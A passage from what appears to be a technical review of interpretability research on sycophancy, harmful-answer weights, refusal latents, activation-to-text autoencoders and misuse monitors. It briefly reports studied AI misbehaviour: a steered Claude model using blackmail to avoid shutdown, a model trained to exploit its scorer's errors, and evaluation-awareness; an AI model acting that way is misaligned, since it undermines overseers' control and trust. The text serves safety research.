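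The descriptions don't prove what the components do, because Yoo and Skapars did not ablate the components to see whether the model's behaviour changed. A component can also transfer between datasets because the datasets share a confounder. All three tests compared deceptive replies with honest ones, and none included sarcasm, a rehearsed line or a tactful truth. The selected components might detect more lies in a new setting and still activate whenever an actor recites a lie from a script.

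## Telling deference from honest agreement

A model that tells a user "Yes, you're right" may be agreeing honestly or giving in. If the user says that 18 − 12 is 6, the reply is honest. If the user says it is 5, and the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer, the same reply is sycophantic, meaning that it defers to the user at the expense of accuracy. It is also close to a lie, because the model asserts something it would normally deny.

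Deference and honest agreement make a clean test because the reply can be word for word the same in both cases, so a probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. Harmful and harmless requests, by contrast, always differ somewhere in their wording, as do most lies and truths. But the user's claim is always true when the agreement is honest and false when it is deference, so a direction that seems to detect deference may only be detecting a false statement.

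### Crossing agreement with correctness

Vennemeyer and colleagues varied agreement and correctness separately, which gives four kinds of reply.

| | The model's answer is correct | The model's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model agrees** | Genuine agreement: both say 18 − 12 = 6 | Sycophantic agreement: both say 18 − 12 = 5 |
| **The model disagrees** | Correct disagreement: the user says 5, the model 6 | Incorrect disagreement: the user says 6, the model 5 |

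A model that can't do the sum might say 5 out of ignorance rather than deference, so the researchers kept only questions the model could clearly answer when asked neutrally. It had to give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the most likely alternative, and to produce it in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

They used nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight adapted from Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary, the sizes of numbers and general knowledge, including some negated versions. For each behaviour, they computed a difference in means at the token that ends the reply. In Llama 3.3 70B, the arithmetic directions had an AUROC of 0.97 at that token but only 0.68 two tokens earlier.

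In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They began to diverge around layer 10 and were nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07, before partly realigning from layer 30. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same general pattern. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions almost never confused agreement with disagreement, but they mislabelled 42% of the sycophantic agreements as genuine. In the late layers, they mislabelled 7%.

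### Agreement plus truth

These results suggest that the model first represents whether a reply agrees with the user and later distinguishes the two kinds of agreement. It could distinguish them without any signal for deference if its activations had one coordinate for whether the reply agrees with the user and another for whether the answer is true. Genuine agreement would then be (1, 1), sycophantic agreement (1, 0), correct disagreement (0, 1) and incorrect disagreement (0, 0).

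If the four kinds are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from sycophantic agreement gives (2/3, −2/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (2/3, 2/3), which is perpendicular to the first direction. An early layer that had not yet computed truth would lack the second coordinate, so the two directions would be identical. The example therefore reproduces both ends of the measured pattern, 0.99 and 0.07, from one general signal for agreement and one for truth.

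The four kinds of reply can also be used to test whether the model has a separate signal for deference. If it does, correct and incorrect disagreement should score about the same along the sycophantic direction, since neither defers. If it has signals only for agreement and truth, incorrect disagreement should score higher than correct disagreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty and deception more broadly.

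After the filter, the model almost never deferred without steering, so the directions appear to come largely from sycophantic replies that the researchers wrote. This is another reason for caution, because processing a false reply that someone else wrote may differ from giving in to a user.

### Steering each behaviour separately

Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with nearly all the true claims and almost none of the false ones. The researchers therefore steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. They also steered a third behaviour, praise for the user. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

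| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is much more selective than most steering of refusal and over-refusal. The selectivity persisted in Qwen3-30B when the researchers first projected out the directions for the other two behaviours.

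The two-coordinate example would also produce this selectivity. Steering along (1, −1) favours replies that agree and are false. When the user's claim is false, agreeing scores 1 along that direction and disagreeing scores −1, so the model shifts towards agreement. When the claim is true, agreeing and disagreeing both score 0, so steering favours neither. Separate control over two behaviours is useful to a developer, but it doesn't prove that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

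A developer would normally want to reduce sycophancy, and the evidence that steering can do this is weaker. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA questions, without filtering for what the model knew. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it from 49.8% to 45.3% of replies, while genuine agreement fell from 6.2% to 6.0%. Relative to the starting rates, these are reductions of about 9% and 3%, a much smaller difference than in percentage points, where the first drop is more than 20 times as large.

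The researchers also used a benchmark of longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief without stating it outright. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards genuine agreement. The number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

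### Praise as a separate behaviour

The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both agreement directions in every layer of Qwen3-30B, with cosines below 0.2. It was readable by layer 8. The examples varied praise independently of correctness, so a model could call the user brilliant and then agree or disagree. They also included lukewarm remarks such as "That's a passable question", so that the direction wouldn't track just any comment about the user.

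But Vennemeyer and colleagues made all the praise excessive by having the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor and then ask about a simple sum. Because they didn't compare flattery with deserved praise, the direction may represent praise in general.

To measure flattery, researchers need to know how much praise a contribution deserves. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate this from the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. For example, "Great job" is more appropriate for a five-year-old who solves an easy sum than for an engineer who does. By this measure, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 15.1% of GPT-5.4's contained excessive praise. Sonnet's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A contrast set for flattery could pair the same compliment with users who do and don't deserve it, as the agreement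 grid pairs the same "yes" with true and false claims.

### Asking about both sides of a topic

A model that agrees that cats make better pets than dogs may be deferring to the user, or it may consistently favour cats. To distinguish the two, *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend having a casual chat and to say whether it agreed, then sampled 20 replies to each statement. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time.

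Seven topics met this standard. For example, the model agreed 100% of the time that cats were better and 95% of the time that dogs were. Books against films did not qualify, because the model agreed 90% of the time that books were better but only 16% of the time that films were. If only the claim about books had been tested, this preference would have been counted as deference. Six other topics concerned well-established facts, such as the shape of the Earth, and agreement with the true side counted as honest agreement.

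To build a steering direction, Buchan pooled both kinds of agreement. He averaged the layer 8 activations just before the reply over trials where the model disagreed, then subtracted the same average over trials where it agreed. Adding this direction should make the model disagree more.

| | Agreement before steering | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic topics | 93.2% | 88.9% |
| True statements | 95.7% | 14.3% |

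The steered model agreed less often that the Earth is round. Across all six facts, including one it had affirmed only 55% of the time, agreement fell by 20%. A test using only false claims would have missed this, because the model already almost never agreed with them.

Buchan tested the direction at several strengths and found the same gap. Random directions produced a gap of 7 points on a subset of the items, compared with 75 for the tested direction. For each topic, he took the lower of the two agreement rates as a measure of sycophancy. This measure predicted how much steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones.

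Buchan argues that the similar starting rates rule out a uniform push towards disagreement. But a model can agree at similar rates even when the strength of its agreement differs greatly. Suppose the model's log-odds of saying yes are 2.6 for an opinion and 7 for a fact, which correspond to probabilities of 93% and 99.9%. Twenty samples would barely distinguish them. Subtracting 5 from both log-odds would lower the probability to about 8% for the opinion and 88% for the fact, close to the gap that Buchan found. The model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on each item would show whether the push was uneven. Buchan notes that his measure of sycophancy may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is.

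### Distinct subspaces, or distinct topics

Buchan also compared the activations behind sycophantic and factual agreement. For each kind, he found the subspace formed by the ten directions along which the activations varied most. He then measured how well the two subspaces aligned, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). They scored 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. Yet the steering direction overlapped with both about equally, with 31% of it in the sycophantic subspace and 33% in the factual one. He concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently but that this direction can't target either one.

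The evidence for distinct subspaces is weaker than it looks. The activations precede the reply, and repeated trials of a prompt differ only in how the reply was sampled, so those trials should all have the same activation. The 54 activations for factual agreement therefore represent only six prompts. The random divisions put copies of the same prompt in both groups, which makes the groups overlap. Any two sets of unrelated topics might look distinct by comparison. A fairer baseline would divide the sycophantic topics themselves into two sets.

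The deference also depended on the prompt's friendly framing. Without steering, agreement on the sycophantic topics Buchan retested was 93% with the casual, friendly prompt but 5% with a neutral one. Steering at half the original strength reduced agreement with true statements from 100% to 70% with the neutral prompt, but only to 97% with the casual one. The friendly framing apparently also made honest agreement less sensitive to steering.

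Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found no such damage in Qwen 3 32B. They steered with a vector built to reduce sycophancy and with vectors for playing a skeptic or a judge. In each case, the model gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones they tried. However, they checked whether the fact appeared in the reply, while Buchan recorded whether the model said yes. Eight true claims is also a very small sample. If steering caused errors on 14% of true claims, the model would still get all eight right about 30% of the time.

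Reducing deference can also make a model less willing to change its mind for good reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared models that dropped a correct answer under pressure alone with models that corrected a wrong one after seeing evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced unjustified reversals by 33 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. The steering directions for the two behaviours were positively aligned, and making them perpendicular before steering gave only modest improvements that varied by model.

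### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference between the studies is the contrast used to build the directions. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a separate direction for each kind of agreement, while Buchan put both kinds in one class. In the two-coordinate example, agreement of both kinds minus disagreement of both kinds gives (1, 0). That direction contains no information about truth, and it has the same cosine, 0.71, with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, so suppressing it would reduce both kinds equally. On this account the studies don't conflict, because Buchan never built a direction that could have been selective.

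The two studies also used different layers and tokens. Buchan steered at layer 8 of 32, before the reply. Vennemeyer and colleagues took activations after the reply, and their selective effects in Qwen3-30B began around layer 20. In early layers, they too found a single agreement signal. But moving to a later layer may not be enough to separate deference from honest agreement, because Buchan's direction still reduced agreement with facts when applied at layer 16 and had almost no effect at layer 24.

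The third difference is a confounder: six of Buchan's seven sycophantic topics were matters of taste, while all his honest agreement concerned facts. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing cases where a model gave in on a fact with cases where it dropped a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma-3-12B, but −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model.

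Probes showed the same difference. In Llama, a probe trained on factual sycophancy had an AUROC of 0.91 on facts but only 0.61 on opinions. In Gemma, the figures were 0.98 and 0.91. Baez and colleagues balanced conversation length and used the same pushback phrases for facts and opinions, but they acknowledge that the datasets may still differ in other ways. In a model like Llama, then, the gap between 89% and 14% could arise because steering affects opinions and facts differently, whether or not the model was deferring.

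One experiment could separate these explanations. It would test a single model on factual questions that it answers correctly when asked neutrally but often gets wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer. Each question would appear with a true claim and a false one. The researcher would build both studies' directions at several layers, before and after the reply, and adjust their strengths so that each reduced sycophantic agreement by the same amount.

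| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The contrast | At the same layer and token, the direction for sycophantic agreement spares true claims and the pooled direction doesn't |
| The layer or token | Neither direction is selective at layer 8, and both become selective at a later layer or after the reply |
| Opinions against facts | The gap between deferential and honest agreement shrinks once both concern facts |

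If steering with even the direction for sycophantic agreement also affected agreement with true claims, the next step would be to steer individual attention heads. Buchan suggests that a few heads may distinguish sycophantic from honest agreement, and that this distinction gets diluted when their outputs are added to the residual stream. In that case, steering those heads should affect only sycophantic agreement. He also considers that the two kinds of agreement may separate only as the model generates its reply, in which case steering heads at one layer should fail too.

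Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) offer some support for the first possibility in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated a small set of early heads that carry the user's stated opinion. This removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely changed accuracy on questions without a stated opinion. The decisive measurement would be how often the ablated model still agrees when the stated opinion is correct.

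### Why a readable distinction can be hard to control

Steering usually adds the same vector to every activation. Let h₁ be an activation during deference and h₂ one during honest agreement. After steering,

(h₁ + αv) − (h₂ + αv) = h₁ − h₂

Adding a steering vector shifts the activations for deference and honest agreement by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same and a probe can distinguish them as well as before. Any selective effect must come from later layers responding differently to that shift in the two cases, and the probe's accuracy doesn't show how they will respond. A developer could get around this by using the probe to decide when to steer, adding the vector only when the model seems to be deferring.

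*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe detected deference much more reliably than steering prevented it. In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream identified replies that abandoned a correct answer with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction raised the model's accuracy after a user's challenge from 42.6% to only 46.9%, while steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%. But the probe's examples included the model's second answer, so it may have detected a retraction already in the text.

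Before a model replies, its activations may contain little linear information about whether it will give in to a user. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that would predict this. In a pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but 0.53 on questions left out. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The same method detected whether the user had pushed back at all with an AUROC of 1. The pilot direction also failed to steer the model. If a researcher had tested it only on the examples used to build it, it would have seemed to predict giving in without controlling it, when it barely predicted giving in on new questions.

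A signal can also be hard to change because the model depends on it for something else. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering the model corrected these errors. Erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did not cause a similar drop, which suggests that the signal overlapped with information the model used to answer.

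Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a word's broader category. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy even though using the model's own output layer to translate its activations into vocabulary revealed no sign of the answer. A more flexible probe also found nothing in about half of the cases where it was tested.

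## Attention heads, weights and sparse features as smaller units

Concepts that are hard to tell apart in the residual stream may be easier to tell apart in a smaller unit, as Buchan suggested for deference in attention heads. Researchers have therefore searched single heads, individual weights and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

Small units can still mix several properties. The 12 heads whose removal stopped Llama-3.1-8B from lying on request may have carried only the instruction to lie. To show that a unit separates harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, a researcher has to find that it responds differently to the two, and that removing it changes how the model handles only the harmful ones. Removing the same number of other units should have less effect. Many studies compare their units with random ones, but few test them on look-alikes.

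### A compact set of weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, worked with the smallest units available, the individual weights a model learns in training. They scored each weight W by how much it helped the model write harmful answers:

I(W) = average of W × ∂L/∂W

L is the loss on a harmful answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score raises the loss and makes harmful answers less likely. The researchers computed the scores on 412 harmful requests, with answers from a copy of the model whose refusals they had disabled. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, spared those that mattered most for these instructions, and set the remaining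 weights with the most negative scores to zero.

The pruning removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. To test whether the models had lost the ability to write harmful answers and not just the willingness, the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful answer. Even then, pruning could reduce the harmfulness score by 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 92% in Qwen2.5-32B, while lowering accuracy on trivia questions by no more than ten points.

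They compared these weights with three other sets:

| Weights removed | Effect on harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring for harmful answers | Large drop | Mostly small, largest on following instructions |
| Random weights of similar size in the same places | None | None |
| Next-highest-scoring for harmful answers | Smaller drop, especially under strong attacks | Worse in Llama, milder in the Qwen models |
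| Highest-scoring for trivia answers | Drop roughly in step with trivia accuracy | Large drop in trivia accuracy |

The last row suggests that the method can't remove some abilities. Its effects also extended across types of harm. For example, removing the weights identified from malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the researchers had excluded prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories.

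Safety training seems to make the set compact. In a series of OLMo-3 checkpoints, with refusal disabled and the same ten-point limit, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the checkpoint trained on example answers and by 94.1% in the one also trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. The checkpoints differ in other ways too, so Orgad and colleagues call for a controlled experiment.

The results on look-alikes are less encouraging. After pruning, Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about financial advice rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but its responses began with an apology 73% of the time. When asked whether harmless counterparts of harmful requests were harmful, Llama wrongly labelled 32% of them harmful, up from 2%.

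The choice of examples may explain this. The researchers had filtered safety-related prompts out of the ordinary instructions, so nothing in the data led the method to spare weights that the model needs for harmless look-alikes. Contrasting harmful requests with ordinary ones can produce a mixture in weights as easily as in directions. Adding harmless financial questions to the ordinary instructions would show whether a more selective set of weights exists.

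With refusal disabled, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive nonsense, which the scoring system rates as harmless. It would help to know whether they also respond to look-alikes with nonsense. The models seem to have kept their knowledge, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, and the pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful, though somewhat less well.

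The study also examined emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader misbehaviour. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* attributes this to the compact set of weights, because training that engages them in one domain would affect the others. In the full paper, however, removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, whereas removing a different set, found using models fine-tuned on bad advice, did. Complying with a harmful request and giving bad advice unprompted therefore seem to depend on different weights.

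### Parts that feed a probe and parts that feed the output

A probe's score also depends on smaller parts of the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces them using transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward network instead of an activation. With transcoders, researchers can trace how much each latent contributes to a number computed later. Earlier work usually traced contributions to the next token's score, and this paper also traces contributions to a probe's score.

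For each prompt, they found the latents that contributed to the probe's score and those that contributed to the next token. They then removed the latents found only in the first group, only in the second, or in both. The table shows the results for two probes in Gemma-2-2B.

| Latents removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
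| Those feeding only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those feeding only the output | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those feeding both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity probe's score fell by more than half, but the next token did not change. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the model uses what the probe detects, even when the probe is accurate.

The design partly guarantees this separation, since the researchers chose the first set of latents because they didn't appear in the trace for the output. Their large contribution to the toxicity score is more surprising. But removing the shared latents lowered that score slightly more and changed the next token in 38% of cases. The truthfulness score depended mostly on shared latents. These probes therefore combine information that affects the next token with information that doesn't.

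A single predicted token is also a narrow measure of the model's behaviour. In one of Palit and colleagues' examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts that a platform "removed" it. The toxicity signal might not affect that word but still affect a reply several sentences later. The result also didn't fully carry over to Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the latents that fed only the truthfulness probe left that probe's score unchanged.

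To claim that a model uses a probed concept, a researcher would need to remove the shared latents and show that the model's behaviour changes as expected for that concept. If the concept is harmful intent, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests but respond as before to harmless requests that resemble them. A changed token isn't enough evidence, because almost any damage to the model could cause that.

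Tracing also showed what some probes were responding to. The toxicity probe relied heavily on two first-layer latents, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs, even though its training data used paired contexts to separate toxic intent from such keywords. The most informative latent for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active on positive and negative texts, so it probably detected film reviews. For truthfulness, one of the strongest latents responded to names of cities and countries.

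The structure of the traces predicted which layers had accurate probes, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accurate probes tended to depend on a few strong latents. But a probe that detects slurs could have the same structure, so the structure can't show whether an accurate probe detects the right concept.

### How latents can isolate a distinction, and how they fail

In principle, sparse autoencoders are well suited to fine distinctions. If a direction mixes alarming words, harmful intent and refusal, an autoencoder could split them into separate latents, and a researcher could keep only the one for intent. The autoencoder learns its latents without labels, so an unbalanced set of labelled examples can't affect them.

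Nothing in the training, however, favours the concepts that people care about. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

where x is an activation and x̂ its reconstruction. Suppose a request for help with a bomb has the activation a + b, where a stands for harmful intent and b for bombs. Separate latents for a and b can reconstruct it exactly, at a penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also has room for a latent that stands for a + b, that latent can do the job alone for λ.

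In feature absorption, a general latent for harmful intent might fire on requests about fraud but not on requests about bombs. A researcher who tested it only on fraud might not notice that it missed bombs. In feature splitting, several narrower latents each cover part of a concept, such as one for harmful chemistry and another for harmful computing. Removing just one would leave the others working, which could make the concept seem unimportant to the model.

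Larger dictionaries leave more room for splitting and absorption. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for many parts of the Qwen3 models. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionaries preserved the model's performance less reliably when their reconstructions replaced the original activations. The researchers suggest splitting and absorption as possible reasons but did not test this directly.

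A latent can also track a topic instead of an intent. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, listed the latents with the most influence on refusal for seven categories of harmful request. They called the latents on all seven lists refusal latents and the rest harm latents. Setting the harm latents to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to random sets of latents 100 times as large reduced it by 5% and 19%, respectively.

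This is good evidence that the harm latents help to cause refusal. But a latent counted as a harm latent if it was missing from at least one category's list, so a latent for drugs would qualify even if it fired as strongly on a pharmacist's question about a safe dose as on a harmful request. Similarly, the latents in Joad and colleagues' shared core could be common to every kind of refusal without representing the decision to refuse.

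### Comparing latents with plain probes

Yeo and colleagues also compared a standard probe on the full activation with a probe that could use only the refusal latents. They trained both on plainly worded requests labelled harmful or harmless, then tested them on harmful requests that had been disguised as harmless and that the model had answered.

| | Plain requests | Disguised harmful requests |
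|---|---|---|
| Gemma, full activation | 85% | 52% |
| Gemma, refusal latents | 88% | 85% |
| Llama, full activation | 97% | 3% |
| Llama, refusal latents | 83% | 66% |

The latents seem to generalise much better, but the scoring counts "harmless" as the correct answer for disguised requests, because the aim was to detect the signal for refusal. Llama's plain probe therefore called 97% of the disguised requests harmful, which they were. A company looking for misuse would prefer that probe, unless it calls everything harmful. Testing it on harmless requests in the same elaborate style would show whether it does.

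Other comparisons favour latents in some settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes earlier work on synthetic bioweapons data in which probes on latents sometimes did better than plain probes if they combined several tokens. A second study reported an advantage for latents after pooling them over several tokens and recording only whether each was active. Pooling may explain some of these gains, so a fair comparison would give the plain probe the same tokens.

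In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to predict refusals in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 75 latents, chosen because their activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts. On a mixture of both, the prediction was 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it beat the baseline by a larger margin, 63.9% to 50%. One latent fired on requests for conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial, but also on requests to find the subject line of a business email. A linear model has to give that latent the same weight in both contexts. The activations may still contain the information needed to predict refusals, because the researchers used only 75 of 12,288 latents and fitted them to the probability of one phrase, "I can't".

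The refusal experiment in He and colleagues' Qwen3 release doesn't test fine distinctions. They searched for refusal latents using one example, in which a user asks how to hack into a computer and the assistant declines. They then steered with those latents to try to make the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests. This pushed the models towards refusal, but refusing XSTest's harmless questions counted as success, so a latent that worked perfectly would cause complete over-refusal. One example also can't separate refusal from an apologetic tone or from the topic of hacking.

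### Harm pressure and the heads that choose an answer

Latents and attention heads can be more informative when studied together. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what they call harm pressure in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement before the question suggested that the user would do harm with the answer.

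The model might have started to represent the wrong answer as true, or it might have still represented the right answer as true but output the wrong one. A latent that marks correct answers remained more active on the right answer in about 93% of cases, which supports the second explanation. The next step was to find where the correct answer was lost.

An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and it copies more information from tokens whose keys match the query. Some heads normally copy the correct answer forward. Researchers found that under harm pressure, a latent called "refuse and redirect" affected the queries, while latents for harmful phrases affected the keys. Together, these latents lowered attention to the correct answer, often below attention to the wrong one. Steering against the refuse-and-redirect latent brought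 accuracy back to 93%, and so did steering against it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads.

An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This fits the researchers' finding that the heads gave the two answers similar attention, but fits less well with a consistent plan to choose the wrong one.

The experiment separates detecting harm from acting on it more clearly than most work on directions, but the harm side was harder to control. Reducing the harm latent on the correct answer didn't reliably restore accuracy, while increasing it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest the model may combine information about harm from many latents and layers, in which case removing one latent would leave the rest in place.

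The refuse-and-redirect latent isn't specific to harm, either. The researchers found that it interacts similarly with a latent for lists of medical symptoms, which the model normally answers by referring the user to a doctor. To test the harm latents, they could replace the harmful statement with an alarming but innocent one, such as a novelist's description of a murder scene. If accuracy fell by as much, the latents would be responding to the subject matter rather than harm.

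### Similar latents with different effects

Researchers typically describe a latent by the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes, but this description may not reveal its role. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked Claude for the colour of grass and found two latents that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged. The second latent mattered for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the code Claude gave for green to the code for blue.

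The researchers could tell the two latents apart by looking at which later latents each connected to. They then tested this method on ten groups of similar latents, asking Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the one that would change the model's answer. Also giving it the downstream connections modestly improved its score from 0.446 to 0.355, which is still closer to the random average of 0.5 than to a perfect 0.

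One of their examples separates discussing desperation from acting on it, two near neighbours whose difference matters for safety. They found several latents related to desperation and tested them in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Most connected to later latents for discussing desperation, and only one connected to latents for acting on it. Steering with that one made the model use blackmail, while steering with the others had no effect. A monitor based on one of the others might raise an alarm whenever someone wrote about a desperate character.

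### Turning activations into text

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, while ordinary language can describe any distinction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to use text as the code between an activation and its reconstruction. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only that description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average of

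‖h − ĥ‖²

Both models started training on summaries written by Claude, which helped keep the descriptions readable. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Neither the squared error nor that percentage directly measures whether a description is true.

Some descriptions do capture information that affects behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but mentioned a reward for even ones, and the model usually chose an even number. They then edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and used the second model to turn the edit into a steering vector. With this vector, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector.

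But the descriptions also contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. This seriously limits their use for separating near neighbours, which often share a theme and differ in one detail. Also, if a white lie and a tactful truth have similar activations, leaving out the difference between them adds very little to the squared error.

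The word "deception" in a description can also be ambiguous. In another experiment, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. The descriptions alone couldn't have settled this, but a separate trace of the model's latents supported the conclusion by showing that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool.

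The same difficulty arose when the researchers searched for signs that Claude believed it was being tested. They wrongly flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations because both were about designing tests. They also rewrote test prompts to look more like real requests while keeping the task the same. Across 11 tests, signs of this belief fell or stayed level. That makes topic a less likely explanation, but the rewriting also removed exam-style wording, which the descriptions might have reflected.

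Descriptions can still help find a concept that nobody thought to look for. The researchers gave an AI auditor a model that had been trained in an earlier study to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. With the descriptions, the auditor could discover this without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

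None of these experiments measures how well the descriptions separate matched near neighbours. A direct test could generate descriptions of activations from white lies and tactful truths about the same situations. A judge would see only the descriptions and decide whether each came from a white lie or a tactful truth, while a plain probe would classify the same activations. If the probe succeeded and the judge failed, the descriptions would be missing a distinction that the activations contain.

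## Training monitors with matched harmless examples

Companies also use probes to screen real traffic for misuse and attacks. Tests of detectors such as Latent Guard, which uses the harmfulness signal, rely on prompt sets in which harmful requests are common. Harmful requests are rare in real traffic, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The cost of running a monitor can then depend more on how well it handles harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones than on how many attacks it catches.

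### Why rare attacks make look-alikes expensive

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose an AI agent reads a million documents. Of these, 1,000 contain an attack, 50,000 are harmless look-alikes and the other 949,000 are ordinary. Two monitors perform equally well on attacks and ordinary documents, but monitor A flags half of the look-alikes and monitor B flags 5%.

| | Number | Flagged by monitor A | Flagged by monitor B |
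|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 950 (95%) |
| Look-alikes | 50,000 | 25,000 (50%) | 2,500 (5%) |
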